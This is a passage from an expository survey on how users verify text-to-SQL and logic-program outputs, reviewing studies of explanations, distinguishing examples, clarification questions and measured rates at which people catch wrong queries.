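Tian and colleagues compared SQLucid with DIY and with MISP, a tool that asks multiple-choice questions about the parts of a query where the model is uncertain. They rebuilt the other two interfaces in the same style and gave all three tools the same SQL model. Thirty university students, half of whom had never used SQL, had ten minutes to work on eight tasks with each tool. The table gives averages, with confidence on a scale from 1 to 7.

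| Tool | Tasks completed, out of 8 | Completed tasks that were correct | Confidence in the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLucid | 6.6 | 85% | 6.42 |
| DIY | 5.4 | 67% | 5.29 |
| MISP | 3.0 | 56% | 3.79 |

SQLucid clearly did best, and people who knew no SQL solved almost as many tasks with it (5.4) as fluent SQL writers (5.9). All 30 participants said they would prefer it for their own work.

The 85% excludes tasks that participants skipped or didn't reach, but Tian and colleagues compare it with the 48% of tasks for which the model's first query was right. Participants solved about 5.6 of the eight tasks, or 70%, so the improvement across all tasks was from 48% to 70%. Participants were also wrong on 15% of the tasks they considered finished, though their average confidence was 6.42 out of 7.

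A smaller experiment with eight people separated the effects of SQLucid's features. With only the written steps, participants completed 4.9 tasks on average and got 81.6% of them right. Adding column highlighting and intermediate results raised these figures to 6.4 tasks and 84.3%. As in the study by Berant and colleagues, links to the data mainly saved time, and participants were nearly as accurate with the text alone. With only eight participants, the 2.7-point difference is weak evidence that the added features improve accuracy.

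One of the researchers also used SQLucid on 100 tasks and solved 89 of them. Five of the failures came from misunderstandings that the interface didn't prevent. One task asked about French citizens, and the query searched the citizenship column for "French", but the database used "France". A sentence such as "keep the records where citizenship is French" looks right to anyone who hasn't checked how the database stores citizenship.

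### When the explanation misdescribes the query

In all of these systems, the user checks an explanation e(z) instead of the logical form z itself. The translation premise requires z to mean the same as the question x, but the user can judge only whether e(z) means the same as x. If it does, the premise holds as long as e(z) also means the same as z, but a user who cannot read z cannot confirm that. Explaining the form therefore adds a fourth premise to the argument for trusting the answer.

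This premise can fail even when the explanation contains nothing false, because a vague sentence may fit several queries. Fan, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Natural Language to SQL Translation with Data-Based Self-Explanations*, discuss a request for all flight numbers on an Airbus A340-300. The table lists two such flights, numbers 7 and 13, but the model's query counts them and returns 2. The query's translation back into English still seemed to match the request. This can happen because a phrase like "the number of flights" is close in wording to "the flight numbers".

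Fan and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by explaining a particular result along with the query. Their system, CycleSQL, rewrites the query to return the underlying rows, labels these rows with the operations that apply to them, and uses rules to fill in a sentence. In this case, the explanation describes the result as a count and ends with "there are 2 flights in total", which someone who wanted a list of flight numbers would probably notice. If a query returns nothing, CycleSQL has no rows to label and can describe only the query.

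Explanations generated by rules can be vague as well. SQLucid's explanation of the airport request begins with "Merge data in table flight and table travel", which leaves unclear what happens to a row in one table that has no match in the other. This was the problem in the aircraft query discussed earlier, where an ordinary `JOIN` dropped the planes that had never flown. To catch the error, the user would have to notice that a plane was missing from the intermediate result.

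Still, fixed rules have an advantage over a language model for generating explanations. They always produce the same sentence for the same form, so an engineer can review each rule once and correct it for all future queries. If a language model writes each explanation afresh, reviewing yesterday's explanations does little to show whether today's is accurate. Tian and colleagues chose rules partly because language models can produce incoherent steps.

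A language model's explanation reads more naturally than one generated by rules, but it can leave out details that matter. SQLucid's rules describe the search for the most popular destination as sorting the groups by size and returning the first record. A model might write only "find the most popular destination", which leaves out that the query returns one destination even if two are tied.

Even careful people make mistakes when they rewrite explanations. Mo and colleagues estimated that 3.1% of the explanatory questions in INSPIRED were still inaccurate after manual correction. A query has 2.1 of these questions on average, so if the errors are independent, about 6% of queries have at least one inaccurate question.

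Mo and colleagues then trained a model to write these questions. Its wording was closer to the human wording when it received the user's original question as well as the piece of the query. Including the user's question may be risky for verification, though. If the query retrieves a country's capital but the user asked for its official language, a model given both could borrow the user's words and wrongly say that the query retrieves the language. A rule that uses only the query can't make this mistake. A system can use a model to polish the output of the rules, as Fan and colleagues suggest, but it should keep the original sentence visible because polishing can change the meaning.

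### An experiment with model-written explanations

Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, tested how much people learn from explanations of logic programs. A conventional learning system had produced the programs from examples. Together they found the most informative test for locating a single faulty part in an electrical circuit. The best test splits the possible faults into two equal groups. If p is the share of faults in the smaller group, the test yields

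−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. With eight possible faults, a 4–4 split yields 1 bit and a 2–6 split about 0.81.

Language models that specialise in code described the programs, a reasoning model combined their descriptions into one explanation, and three models graded the explanations. On programs from two earlier studies, the graders preferred these explanations to hand-written templates. For the circuit programs, human experts reviewed the top quarter of the explanations before participants saw any. The experts found that some highly graded explanations for one of the three teaching tasks had a critical error because they ignored the circuit's structure.

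Ai and colleagues then analysed the results of 144 people who practised on circuits and went on to solve problems about circuits, blocked water pipes and searching a sorted list. Forty only practised, 62 also read the model-written explanations, and 42 also read short explanations by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on any kind of problem. Among the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, those who read expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than either other group. This result comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis, so it needs confirmation.

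Learning a strategy from a program is different from checking whether a program matches a question, and short explanations might work better for checking. But the grading results are directly relevant to anyone building a two-stage system. A high rating from another language model does not establish that an explanation is accurate, and an explanation that models rate highly may not help people.

### Making a solver's search readable

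A paraphrase explains what the form means. When the executor is a logic solver, the user may also want to know how the answer follows from the form, because the solver can apply many rules to reach it. The solver's search is deterministic, but the user normally sees none of it.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Integration Brings Causal and Reliable Reasoning Proofs*, make it visible with a system called CaRing. A language model translates a problem into Prolog, and a *meta-interpreter*, which is a Prolog program that runs other Prolog programs, records how each conclusion was reached. One of their examples asks for Morty's grandparent. These are the lines that matter:

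| Prolog | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `mother_of(morty, beth).` | Beth is Morty's mother |
| `father_of(beth, rick).` | Rick is Beth's father |
| `parent_of(X, Y) :- mother_of(X, Y).` | A mother is a parent |
| `parent_of(X, Y) :- father_of(X, Y).` | A father is a parent |
| `grandparent_of(X, Y) :- parent_of(X, Z), parent_of(Z, Y).` | A parent's parent is a grandparent |

To prove a statement, Prolog looks for a rule whose conclusion matches it and then tries to prove the rule's conditions. The meta-interpreter does the same but attaches the proof of the conditions to each conclusion. Its output here is a nested expression that amounts to the following:

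1. Beth is Morty's mother, so she is his parent.
2. Rick is Beth's father, so he is her parent.
3. Therefore Rick is Morty's grandparent.

The proof leaves out dead ends and unused facts, which reduces the work of checking, much as provenance highlighting does for a table. If the program has no negation, a mistake in a line that the proof doesn't use cannot make the conclusion false, so the user only has to check the lines that appear, which might be five in a program of 100.

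Yang, Li and colleagues measured how closely the proofs matched reference proofs. They treat each proof as a network of statements and count the changes needed to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes) / (size of the larger network)

A wrong answer scores zero. The table gives results in percent for the open model Code Llama 34B on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems in simple English, and on a subset of the GSM8K word problems:

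| Method | ProofWriter, answers | ProofWriter, proofs | GSM8K, answers | GSM8K, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 52.0 | 15.8 | 35.2 | 13.0 |
| CaRing | 96.5 | 81.0 | 42.2 | 22.9 |

The low scores on GSM8K are largely due to wrong answers from a model that is weak by current standards. The measure compares proofs with references, so it doesn't test whether readers can follow them. The raw proofs are also in Prolog notation, so a non-expert would still need a paraphrase of each step, which could also be vague or wrong.

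Proofs of this kind explain only what the solver derived. If the answer is that a statement does not follow from the facts, the meta-interpreter has no proof to show, and the user has to trust that the search was complete, which isn't guaranteed. Prolog's usual strategy can loop forever, for instance when one rule defines "parent" through "offspring" and another defines "offspring" through "parent". CaRing avoids this by searching to a limited depth and gradually raising the limit, but in the experiments it stopped at a depth of 20, so a conclusion that needed a deeper proof would have looked the same as one that does not follow.

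## Choosing between logical forms by their results on small examples

A user who cannot read a logical form, and cannot confirm that a paraphrase of it is accurate, can still judge what the form does. The system can run several candidate forms on a small table, display the different results and ask which one is right. A *distinguishing example* for two forms z₁ and z₂ is a context c′ on which their answers differ:

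⟦z₁⟧_c′ ≠ ⟦z₂⟧_c′

For instance, changing one cell of the A-League table made the league query and the cup query return different results. Because the executor produces these results, the user doesn't have to rely on an explanation of the form. The user still has to work out the right answer for a few rows of data.

### How APEL chooses a form

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, describe a system called APEL, which handles each question as follows:

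1. Codex writes 4,000 SQL queries for the question. APEL discards those that don't run, groups queries that give the same results on 1,000 random databases, and keeps the 16 largest groups as candidates. A candidate's starting probability depends on how often Codex wrote it.
2. APEL searches for a small database on which the most probable candidates give different results.
3. The user sees the question, the database and up to six results, and picks the right result or "none of the above".
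4. APEL raises the probability of the candidates that returned the chosen result and lowers the others.
5. It repeats this with new databases until one candidate's probability exceeds 0.9 or the user has answered three times. It then returns the most probable candidate.

One of their examples asks for the first names of students who have both a cat and a dog. A plausible but wrong query lists the first names of cat owners and of dog owners, then returns the names on both lists. Suppose APEL has this query and two others as candidates and finds a database of four students: Alice Jones has a dog, Alice Smith has a cat, Ben Lee has both, and Cara Diaz has a cat.

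| What the candidate returns | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First names on both lists | 0.5 | Alice, Ben |
| First names of students who own both animals | 0.3 | Ben |
| First names of students who own either animal | 0.2 | Alice, Alice, Ben, Cara |

If the user always answers correctly, the expected information from the answer is −Σ p log₂ p, where each p is the total probability of the candidates that return a particular result. The three results here are all different, so the example is worth

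−0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 1.49 bits

Without Alice Smith, the first two candidates would both return only Ben. The example would then isolate the third candidate and be worth

−0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits

APEL would therefore choose the database with both Alices.

Users make mistakes, so APEL initially assumes that they know the right result 70% of the time and otherwise pick at random. With three options, and leaving out "none of the above", the chance of picking the right one is 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8, and the chance of picking each wrong one is 0.1. If the user picks "Ben", APEL multiplies each starting probability by the chance of that answer and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

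| Candidate | Before | Chance of the answer "Ben" | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names on both lists | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Owners of both animals | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Owners of either animal | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The right query is now more probable than the one that Codex preferred. If the user chooses its result again on another example where all three queries give different results, its probability rises to 0.96 and APEL stops. Allowing for mistakes also lowers the expected information, from 1.49 to 0.61 bits for the example with both Alices and from 0.72 to 0.26 bits for the other.

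### Why the database should be small

The sample databases that come with Spider contain 33,295 records on average, too many for anyone to find the right answer by eye. APEL's databases contained about 10 records in total for each question. In a simulation with a user who never made mistakes, APEL selected the right query 81% of the time after one round and 91% after up to three. When the simulated user instead judged results on the sample databases, for one round, the figure was 86%. The small databases therefore gave somewhat less information per round, but a real person could answer questions about them.

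To find a small database, APEL first generates many large random ones and keeps the most informative. It then repeatedly removes 5% of the records at random, trying up to 20 times to find a removal that loses no information. It considers only databases with at most 30 records and chooses the smaller of two equally informative ones.

People also found databases confusing when they were too small or unrealistic, such as when they had to find the youngest person in a table of one or read that the United States is in Asia. APEL therefore copies values from the sample database and tries to avoid examples that make a query trivial. The number of records is only a rough measure of effort, since it doesn't reflect how hard the arithmetic is. One question required participants to add 170,115 and 50,456.

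APEL's search can take several minutes, so Zhong and colleagues prepared the databases in advance. Someone waiting for an answer would need a faster method, and a promising candidate is the solver that Klopfenstein and colleagues used to test text-to-SQL systems. When it found a database on which two queries gave different results, it took less than four seconds on average. Allowing two rows per table instead of one exposed many more differences, but allowing more than three added little. *Bound to be Complete* (2026) uses a solver to look for a single database that sorts 50 or 100 queries into groups by their results.

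### Non-programmers relabel part of Spider

Zhong and colleagues tested APEL on 240 questions from Spider with 11 university students who had no computer science degree and no experience with SQL. The students watched a 12-minute tutorial. On average, 2.5 students worked on each question, and each of them judged 1.84 examples with about eight records. The table gives the percentage of questions with a correct query, using Spider's own difficulty levels:

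| Source of the query | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's first choice | 78 | 65 | 43 | 36 | 59 |
| APEL with one student | 75 | 71 | 65 | 49 | 67 |
| APEL with all students' answers | 83 | 80 | 73 | 47 | 75 |
| Spider's original experts | 93 | 78 | 63 | 50 | 75 |
| Ceiling: a correct candidate exists | 91 | 91 | 92 | 69 | 88 |

People who knew no SQL matched the experts overall and did better on hard questions. But the experts had written their queries without a parser's help, and the 75% combines answers from several students. An ordinary user works alone, so the 67% for one student is more relevant to checking answers, though ordinary users do know what they meant by their own questions.

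To judge the results, two of the researchers had themselves used APEL to relabel all 240 questions, which could have favoured APEL. They kept Spider's label when a question was ambiguous, and Spider's corresponding author endorsed their 61 corrections.

Some of the errors they found involved ties and joins, like those described earlier. Others involved values the annotators had not considered. For a question about how many countries are republics, the original query looked for the government form "Republic", which left out every "Federal Republic". A reader could easily miss this in the query but would see it in the result on a table with one country of each kind.

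In 12% of the questions, no candidate was right, which accounts for almost half of the errors that remained. Zhong and colleagues attribute mistakes in the students' answers to three causes:

- **Ambiguous questions.** "Houses or apartments with more than 1 room" could require extra rooms of the apartments only or of both.
- **Hard arithmetic.** Some examples called for something like the average of eight nine-digit numbers.
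- **Impossible data.** Sorting people by age and by date of birth should amount to the same thing. APEL separated the two queries with a database in which ages and birthdays didn't match, and this confused people.

Letting users flag examples that contain impossible data could help. TiCoder, a similar system for ordinary code, shows the user a test on which candidate programs give different results. The user can accept the test, reject it, or mark it as undefined because the input should never occur (*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, 2024). In a study of 15 professional developers described in *Intent Formalization* (2026), participants judged AI-generated code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it.

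### Asking about behaviour in words

Some distinguishing examples are too laborious for a person to work through. Socrates, a tool presented in *Choose, Don't Label* (Barnaby, Ding and colleagues, 2026), instead describes a kind of input and asks what should happen. For example, if a table has several rows for the same user, should the program return one row per user, one per user and date, or one per original row? Each answer covers a group of candidates, and Socrates tries to keep the groups even so that any answer eliminates many candidates.

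Eighteen computer science students answered 88.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 64.1% of questions about specific inputs. For tables the gap was smaller, 93.8% against 86.7%. The students had to type out the right table themselves, while APEL's users only pick one, so the study doesn't show that Socrates would work better than APEL. Socrates also uses GPT-4o to phrase its questions in ordinary language and doesn't check the result, so the user again depends on an explanation that could be wrong.

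*PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) applies the same measure of information to features of SQL queries. Its interface groups candidate queries by what they do and prompts the user about the feature that would narrow them down most. In a study with 12 people, it helped them notice readings of a question they hadn't expected.

### When the data may be wrong too

APEL assumes that the only uncertainty is about the query. Liang, Mei and Fan (2026), in *AskWise*, also consider possible repairs to the data. In their example, a user asks for total revenue. Three completed orders are worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order has no recorded amount. The user may or may not want to count pending orders, and the missing amount may be $0 or $50:

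| Query | Amount is $0 | Amount is $50 |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | $100 | $150 |
| Completed orders only | $100 | $100 |

SQL skips the missing amount, so both queries return $100 on the current data. A system that merged queries with the same result would not detect that the choice between them matters.

AskWise treats each cell of this table as a combination of a form z and a repaired context c. It asks about a choice only after finding two remaining combinations that differ in that choice alone and give different answers. It would not compare all orders at $50 with completed orders at $0, because either change could explain the difference in answers.

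Suppose AskWise runs the all-orders query with both amounts and gets $100 and $150. The amount evidently matters, so it asks the user for it. If the user says $0, AskWise runs the completed-orders query, gets $100 again and returns $100 without asking whether pending orders count. If the user says $50, the two queries disagree and AskWise asks which orders to include. The rule for stopping is that

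⟦z⟧_c = y for every remaining combination (z, c)

Liang and colleagues call this agreement an answer certificate. It guarantees that y is right under these conditions:

- One of the starting combinations pairs the intended query with the true data.
- The user answers every question truthfully.
- AskWise has run every remaining combination, and each would give the same result if run again.

A truthful answer never eliminates the correct combination, so that combination is still among those that remain when they all agree on y. This argument addresses both the data premise and the translation premise, but only for the listed repairs, so an unlisted error in one of the completed orders would go unnoticed.

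The certificate also applies only to the answer, not to the logical form. If the pending amount is $0, both queries give the right total, so the user still doesn't know which one is the intended query. Anyone who wants to run the query again next month has to choose between them, because the pending amount may have changed.

In 1,920 simulated conversations about sales data, each starting with 16 combinations, a system that answered from one combination without asking anything was wrong 580 times. Asking about every choice took four questions per conversation, and 79% of those questions made no difference to the answer. AskWise was always right and asked 0.84 questions on average when it asked each question as soon as it had evidence that the choice mattered. The perfect score follows from the set-up, because the simulated users were always truthful and the correct combination was always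 on the list. The reduction in questions is informative, but the experiment doesn't measure how often real users would answer correctly.

### Showing how to ask for a different form

A user who knows that a form is wrong may not know how to get a better one. A *counterfactual explanation* tells someone what small change to an input would have led to a different outcome, such as how much more income an applicant would have needed to get a loan. Tolkachev, Mell and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Natural Language Interfaces*, apply the idea to semantic parsing. Given a request x₀ that failed and the result y₀ that the user wanted, their system finds the request x that

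minimizes d(x, x₀) subject to ⟦f(x)⟧ = y₀

where f is the proposing model and d measures how far apart two sentences are in meaning.

One test of this method used BabyAI, a simulated maze in which an agent follows commands. If someone types "Go to the blue circle", the parser fails because its vocabulary includes "ball" but not "circle". The user then demonstrates the intended route. The system goes through the sentences that a small grammar allows and keeps those that the parser turns into programs consistent with the route. It then shows the user "Go to the blue ball", the remaining sentence closest to the original command.

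In the first of two studies, 50 people compared three suggested rewordings of a command and chose the one closest to it in meaning. In the second, 50 people wrote commands for a series of tasks and saw a suggestion after each. The table also covers simpler versions of the method:

| Suggestions based on | Chosen as closest in meaning | Commands that worked, last 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Command and demonstration | 41.4% | 50.8% |
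| Command only | 34.0% | 49.2% |
| Demonstration only | 24.6% | 46.2% |
| No suggestions | – | 10.2% |

Most of the improvement came from showing users any sentence the parser could handle. Tailoring the sentence to the user's command and goal added less than five points. Current language models would have little trouble with "circle", so these sentences would now help more by showing users which wording selects which reading, as with "how many patients" and "how many examinations" in the hospital example.

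The method requires the desired result in advance, which someone asking a database a question usually doesn't know. A system could instead let the user pick the right result on a distinguishing example, then search for a wording that produces a matching form. It would still need a set of sentences to search. Tolkachev and colleagues used a grammar written for BabyAI and found that text generated without a grammar could be unnatural.

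### When the right form is missing

If the correct logical form is not among the candidates, choosing between them cannot produce it. APEL's "none of the above" option doesn't solve this problem. If every candidate's result is shown, that response is equally unlikely under all of them, so it leaves their probabilities unchanged and APEL still returns the most probable one. A system meant for verification should treat "none of the above" as a reason to generate new candidates or to give no answer.

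Longer lists of candidates help only up to a point. By Spider's original labels, Codex's first choice was right for 72% of questions, the top 16 candidates included a right one for 94%, and the top 32 included one for 95%.

A model sampled many times may also keep giving the same reading of an ambiguous question. In *AMBROSIA* (2024), a benchmark of such questions, the best model tested gave queries for all the readings only 1.9% of the time. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (2026) finds that newer models can often write the queries they leave out. When asked about each missed reading in a separate, unambiguous question, they got 49% to 66% right. But even when a model could handle every reading separately, it returned all of them for the ambiguous question only 12% to 28% of the time.

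This suggests asking for a question's possible meanings before asking for SQL. In *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025), a language model lists possible meanings in ordinary language, a second model adds any that are missing, and a parser translates each one into SQL.

Missing forms are also a problem for AskWise. When Liang and colleagues had two language models propose up to four queries for each of 155 ambiguous questions, 67 of the 208 reference answers were missing for one model and 62 for the other. A few were missing only because a query listed its columns in a different order. The certificate would not show that a form was missing. If all the candidates share a mistake, they agree, and AskWise returns the wrong answer without asking anything.

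### When agreement on examples is not enough

As with the spurious forms discussed earlier, two forms that agree on every example so far may still differ on the next one. Liang and colleagues ran 1,206 pairs of competing queries that agreed on the original data. After they swapped two values in one column, 424 of the pairs disagreed. They constructed the swaps themselves, so this doesn't show how often real corrections would make competing queries disagree.

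Barnaby and colleagues tested earlier methods that pick examples from a fixed set of inputs and stop when the remaining candidate programs agree on all of them. The methods returned a wrong program in about 25% of tasks with tables and other structured data, and in about 15% of tasks with images, even though the right program was always among the candidates and a simulated user always answered correctly.

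Searching for new databases catches more differences than using a fixed set does, but a search with a size limit can still miss some. In a simple example from *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026), one query lists each VIP customer name once, and another lists a name once for every VIP customer who has it. No table with a single row can separate these queries, because they differ only when two VIP customers share a name. In one set of query pairs, a solver found no differences up to a size limit, but a fifth of the pairs were not equivalent, and two pairs needed more than 1,000 rows to show it. A table of that size is too large to use as a multiple-choice question, so a system would have to describe the difference in words.

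For some queries, mathematics can establish when to stop searching. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* proves that if two queries of a certain kind differ at all, they differ on a database with at most

2^w × |Q| rows

where |Q| is the number of times the query refers to a table, and w depends on how many columns affect the number of duplicate rows in the result. For the VIP queries, this gives 2¹ × 1 = 2. If a complete search up to the limit finds no difference, the queries are equivalent and the system can safely treat them as one candidate. The basic result covers queries that join tables and select rows with particular values, and extensions cover some comparisons such as "greater than 100". Queries with averages or left joins fall outside it.

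## Measuring how often users catch a wrong logical form

A user choosing between candidate logical forms can tell that at least one is wrong when their results differ. Most systems show a single answer, which the user has to accept or reject without that comparison. Few experiments have measured how well people judge a single answer when they can see its logical form or an explanation of the form.

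### What to measure

A useful experiment reports four things:

- the share of right answers that users accept, written *a* below
- the share of wrong answers that users reject, or the catch rate, written *r*
- the time users take
- the same figures for a comparison group that sees only the answer

A single accuracy figure is not enough, because it depends on how often the system is right. If a system is right with frequency s, the share of correct judgements is

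s × a + (1 − s) × r

A user who accepts every answer without reading anything has a = 1 and r = 0, and so scores s. If the system is right 95% of the time, this user judges 95% of answers correctly but never catches an error.

A user who rejects every answer catches every error, so the catch rate is not enough on its own. An explanation can also raise the share of wrong answers users reject (r) and lower the share of right answers they accept (a), or the reverse, by changing how willing they are to accept answers in general. The quantity a + r − 1 helps to separate this from a real improvement. It is 0 for someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and 1 for someone who never makes a mistake.

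The comparison group matters because people can reject some wrong answers without any explanation, for instance when a system answers a "how many" question with a name. Only the difference between the groups shows what the logical form contributed.

### An experiment with people who could not read SQL

The most direct test comes from *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (Rai, Weiland and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 97 undergraduates with no programming background. Each practised on ten questions from Spider, then judged a parser's answers to 30 others. The parser, a fine-tuned version of the small language model T5-base, had answered 17 of the 30 correctly.

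For each question, participants saw the answer, a few sample rows from the database and an explanation. They never saw the SQL query. After each judgement, a message told them whether the answer had really been right. Rai and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of three levels of explanation:

- **Low:** the parser's confidence in its query, as a percentage.
- **Medium:** the confidence score, plus highlighting on the words of the question that had influenced the parser most.
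- **High:** all of this, plus an account of the query in plain English, one step at a time, with the data that each step produced.

For a question about the airport with code "AKO", the high-level explanation described taking all the airports, keeping those with that code and returning their names. Only this level of explanation describes the logical form. The confidence score and highlighted words describe the model that proposed it, and users cannot check the translation with them.

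| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 30 | 32 | 35 |
| Right answers accepted | 68.8% | 68.6% | 72.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 49.5% | 48.6% | 45.3% |
| All judgements correct | 60.4% | 59.9% | 60.9% |
| Average time per question | 17 s | 18 s | 36 s |

The step-by-step account doubled the time taken and left overall accuracy unchanged. Compared with the low group, the high group accepted 4.0 points more of the right answers and 4.2 points more of the wrong ones. Since a + r − 1 is 0.18 for both groups, the explanation seems to have made people slightly more likely to accept any answer, without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. With about 30 people in each group, differences this small could also be chance. Accepting every answer would have scored 56.7%, only about four points less than the participants achieved.

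No group saw the answer alone, but the low group saw little else. The parser's confidence was above 95% on every question, including those it got wrong, so the score was almost no help in deciding which answers to reject. It may still have persuaded some people. One participant remarked on seeing the system "99.99% certain" about a wrong answer.

Rai and colleagues favor the medium level, mainly because that group became more accurate during the session while the other two became less accurate. This evidence is weak because the medium group had the lowest overall accuracy. Longer reading was associated with better judgements in the medium and high groups, but people chose how long to read, so the careful readers may have been more motivated.

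Step-by-step explanations can probably do better than this experiment shows. The high level added a confidence score and highlighted words to the steps, and participants complained about the length. All 97 people also judged the same 13 wrong answers, so a different set of errors could have given quite different rates. The parser was weak by today's standards, with 57.9% accuracy on Spider's development questions, and some of its mistakes may be kinds that current models rarely make.

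### What these rates imply for an accepted answer

A user who has just accepted an answer wants to know how likely it is to be right. By Bayes' rule, the probability is

s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × (1 − r))

The numerator counts the right answers that the user accepts, and the denominator adds the wrong ones that slip through. For the high group, this gives

0.567 × 0.728 / (0.567 × 0.728 + 0.433 × 0.547) ≈ 63.5%

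The table applies the high group's rates to 1,000 questions. The columns show the parser in the experiment, a system about as accurate as the best ones on BIRD, and a much better system.

| | System right 56.7% of the time | System right 80% of the time | System right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 412 | 582 | 691 |
| Right answers rejected | 154 | 218 | 259 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 237 | 109 | 27 |
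| Wrong answers rejected | 196 | 91 | 23 |
| Share of accepted answers that are right | 63.5% | 84.2% | 96.2% |
| Share of rejected answers that were right | 44% | 71% | 92% |

With the best system, checking raises the reliability of accepted answers from 95% to 96.2%. The user rejects 259 right answers to catch 23 wrong ones, or about 11 for every error caught. Even without counting the user's time, checking is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 11 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. With the parser in the experiment, the user rejects 0.8 right answers for every error caught.

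This assumes that people accept and reject answers at the same rates however accurate the system is, which is unlikely. A strong system's remaining errors may be harder to spot, and people who seldom meet an error may stop looking for one. They would probably also reject fewer right answers. Suppose they accept 95% of right answers and catch only 20% of wrong ones. Then 95.8% of the answers they accept are right, only slightly more than the 95% they would get by accepting everything.

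Designers can use the same formula to set a target. If a system is right 95% of the time and users accept 95% of its right answers, they need to catch about 82% of its wrong answers for accepted answers to be 99% reliable. The participants in this experiment caught a much smaller share.

### Tools for repairing wrong queries

*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compared three tools with direct editing of the SQL. DIY provides step-by-step explanations and drop-down menus, MISP asks the user questions, and SQLVis draws the query as a graph of its tables and columns. The 26 participants were nine novices, ten people with intermediate SQL skills and seven experienced users. Each worked for 45 minutes on queries that earlier neural parsers had got wrong, with a randomly chosen tool for each query, and finished 22 tasks on average.

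| Tool | Correct repairs | Average time for a correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| Direct editing | 55% | 110 s |
| DIY | 56% | 111 s |
| SQLVis | 60% | 116 s |
| MISP | 53% | 129 s |

None of the differences in this table is statistically significant. Query difficulty mattered much more than the tool. Participants repaired 73% of the easy queries, 63% of the medium ones and 30% of the hard ones. On easy queries, direct editing was the fastest, taking 32 seconds compared with 56 to 96 seconds for the tools.

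Two decisions about the data make the comparison hard to interpret. When someone had a tool available but ignored it, Ning and colleagues counted the task as direct editing. Experienced users ignored DIY and SQLVis about half the time, much more often than novices did, so they are overrepresented in the direct-editing results. This could hide a benefit of the tools. The researchers also left out queries that a participant skipped without changing, which made up less than 10% of the data. Some of these may have been wrong queries that the participant thought were right, which are the most interesting cases for verification.

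Every query in the experiment was wrong, so the study could not measure how often people reject a correct one. The results offer weak evidence that people need different help to find errors than to repair them. Half the participants ranked DIY as the most useful option, and most said it helped them identify the wrong part of a query, but half found it useless for repairs, where its limited menus restricted them. A tool like this could help users catch wrong queries more often without raising the score that Ning and colleagues measured.

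### Users who can read the query

People who know SQL can check the logical form itself. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) recruited 20 analysts and graduate students with SQL skills through a freelancing site and randomly split them into two groups of ten. One group used a commercial tool built on GPT-4o, which wrote a query for each question and displayed it in an editor. The other group wrote SQL by hand in Snowflake, a data platform. Both groups worked on the same 12 questions from BIRD, with hints explaining ambiguous phrases.

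| | With the GPT-4o tool | Writing SQL by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 55 of 120 (46%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Average time per question | 418 s | 629 s |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Wrong answers that looked plausible | 34 of 65 | 26 of 43 |

The tool reduced the time taken by 31%, measured on a logarithmic scale to limit the influence of a few very slow tasks. Accuracy was 18 points lower in the tool group, but this difference is less certain (p = 0.08), with a 95% confidence interval from a 39-point loss to a 2-point gain. One person in the tool group got time-outs on 11 of the 12 questions. Without that person, the group's accuracy is 50%.

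The plausible wrong answers in the last row of the table came from queries that ran normally and returned a believable result. For example, one question asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people with the tool submitted a query that used `'%Adam%'`, which matches "Adam" anywhere in the name. It also counted Douglas Adams and others with that surname, so it returned 39 instead of 21. The pattern was visible in the query, and all four people could read SQL.

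Participants' own remarks were a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. Eleven people left usable recordings of themselves thinking aloud, four of them from the tool group. When these four expressed satisfaction at some point during a task, their final answer was right 57% of the time, against 38% when they did not, a difference that could easily be chance. For people writing SQL by hand, the figures were 65% and 67%. (Some of these remarks concerned an intermediate step and not the final answer.)

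The first version of the study, from November 2025, reported the opposite result, with accuracy rising from 50% to 75% when people used the tool. Ipeirotis and Zheng later could not trace those figures to the graded answers. They regraded every submitted query by running it, and the advantage reversed. They also withdrew the first version's findings on trust and workload because they had no data from a properly administered questionnaire.

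Even the revised study doesn't show how often users catch a wrong query. The researchers had no record of the query that the model first wrote for each question, so they can't tell how many wrong answers came from model errors that users missed and how many came from correct queries that users made wrong. They recommend a follow-up study that plants wrong queries and counts how many people notice them.

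### Experiments with newer models

Zhang, Roy and Yang (2026), in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, measured both acceptance and rejection of long queries written by a language model. The participants were 20 students who had taken a database course, and none used an AI assistant. Each student judged two queries, one shown whole and the other split into smaller queries, each with its own question.

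| | Whole query | Divided query |
|---|---|---|
| Right queries accepted | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Wrong queries rejected | 4 of 11 (36%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Median time on right queries | 947 s | 708 s |
| Median time on wrong queries | 486 s | 931 s |

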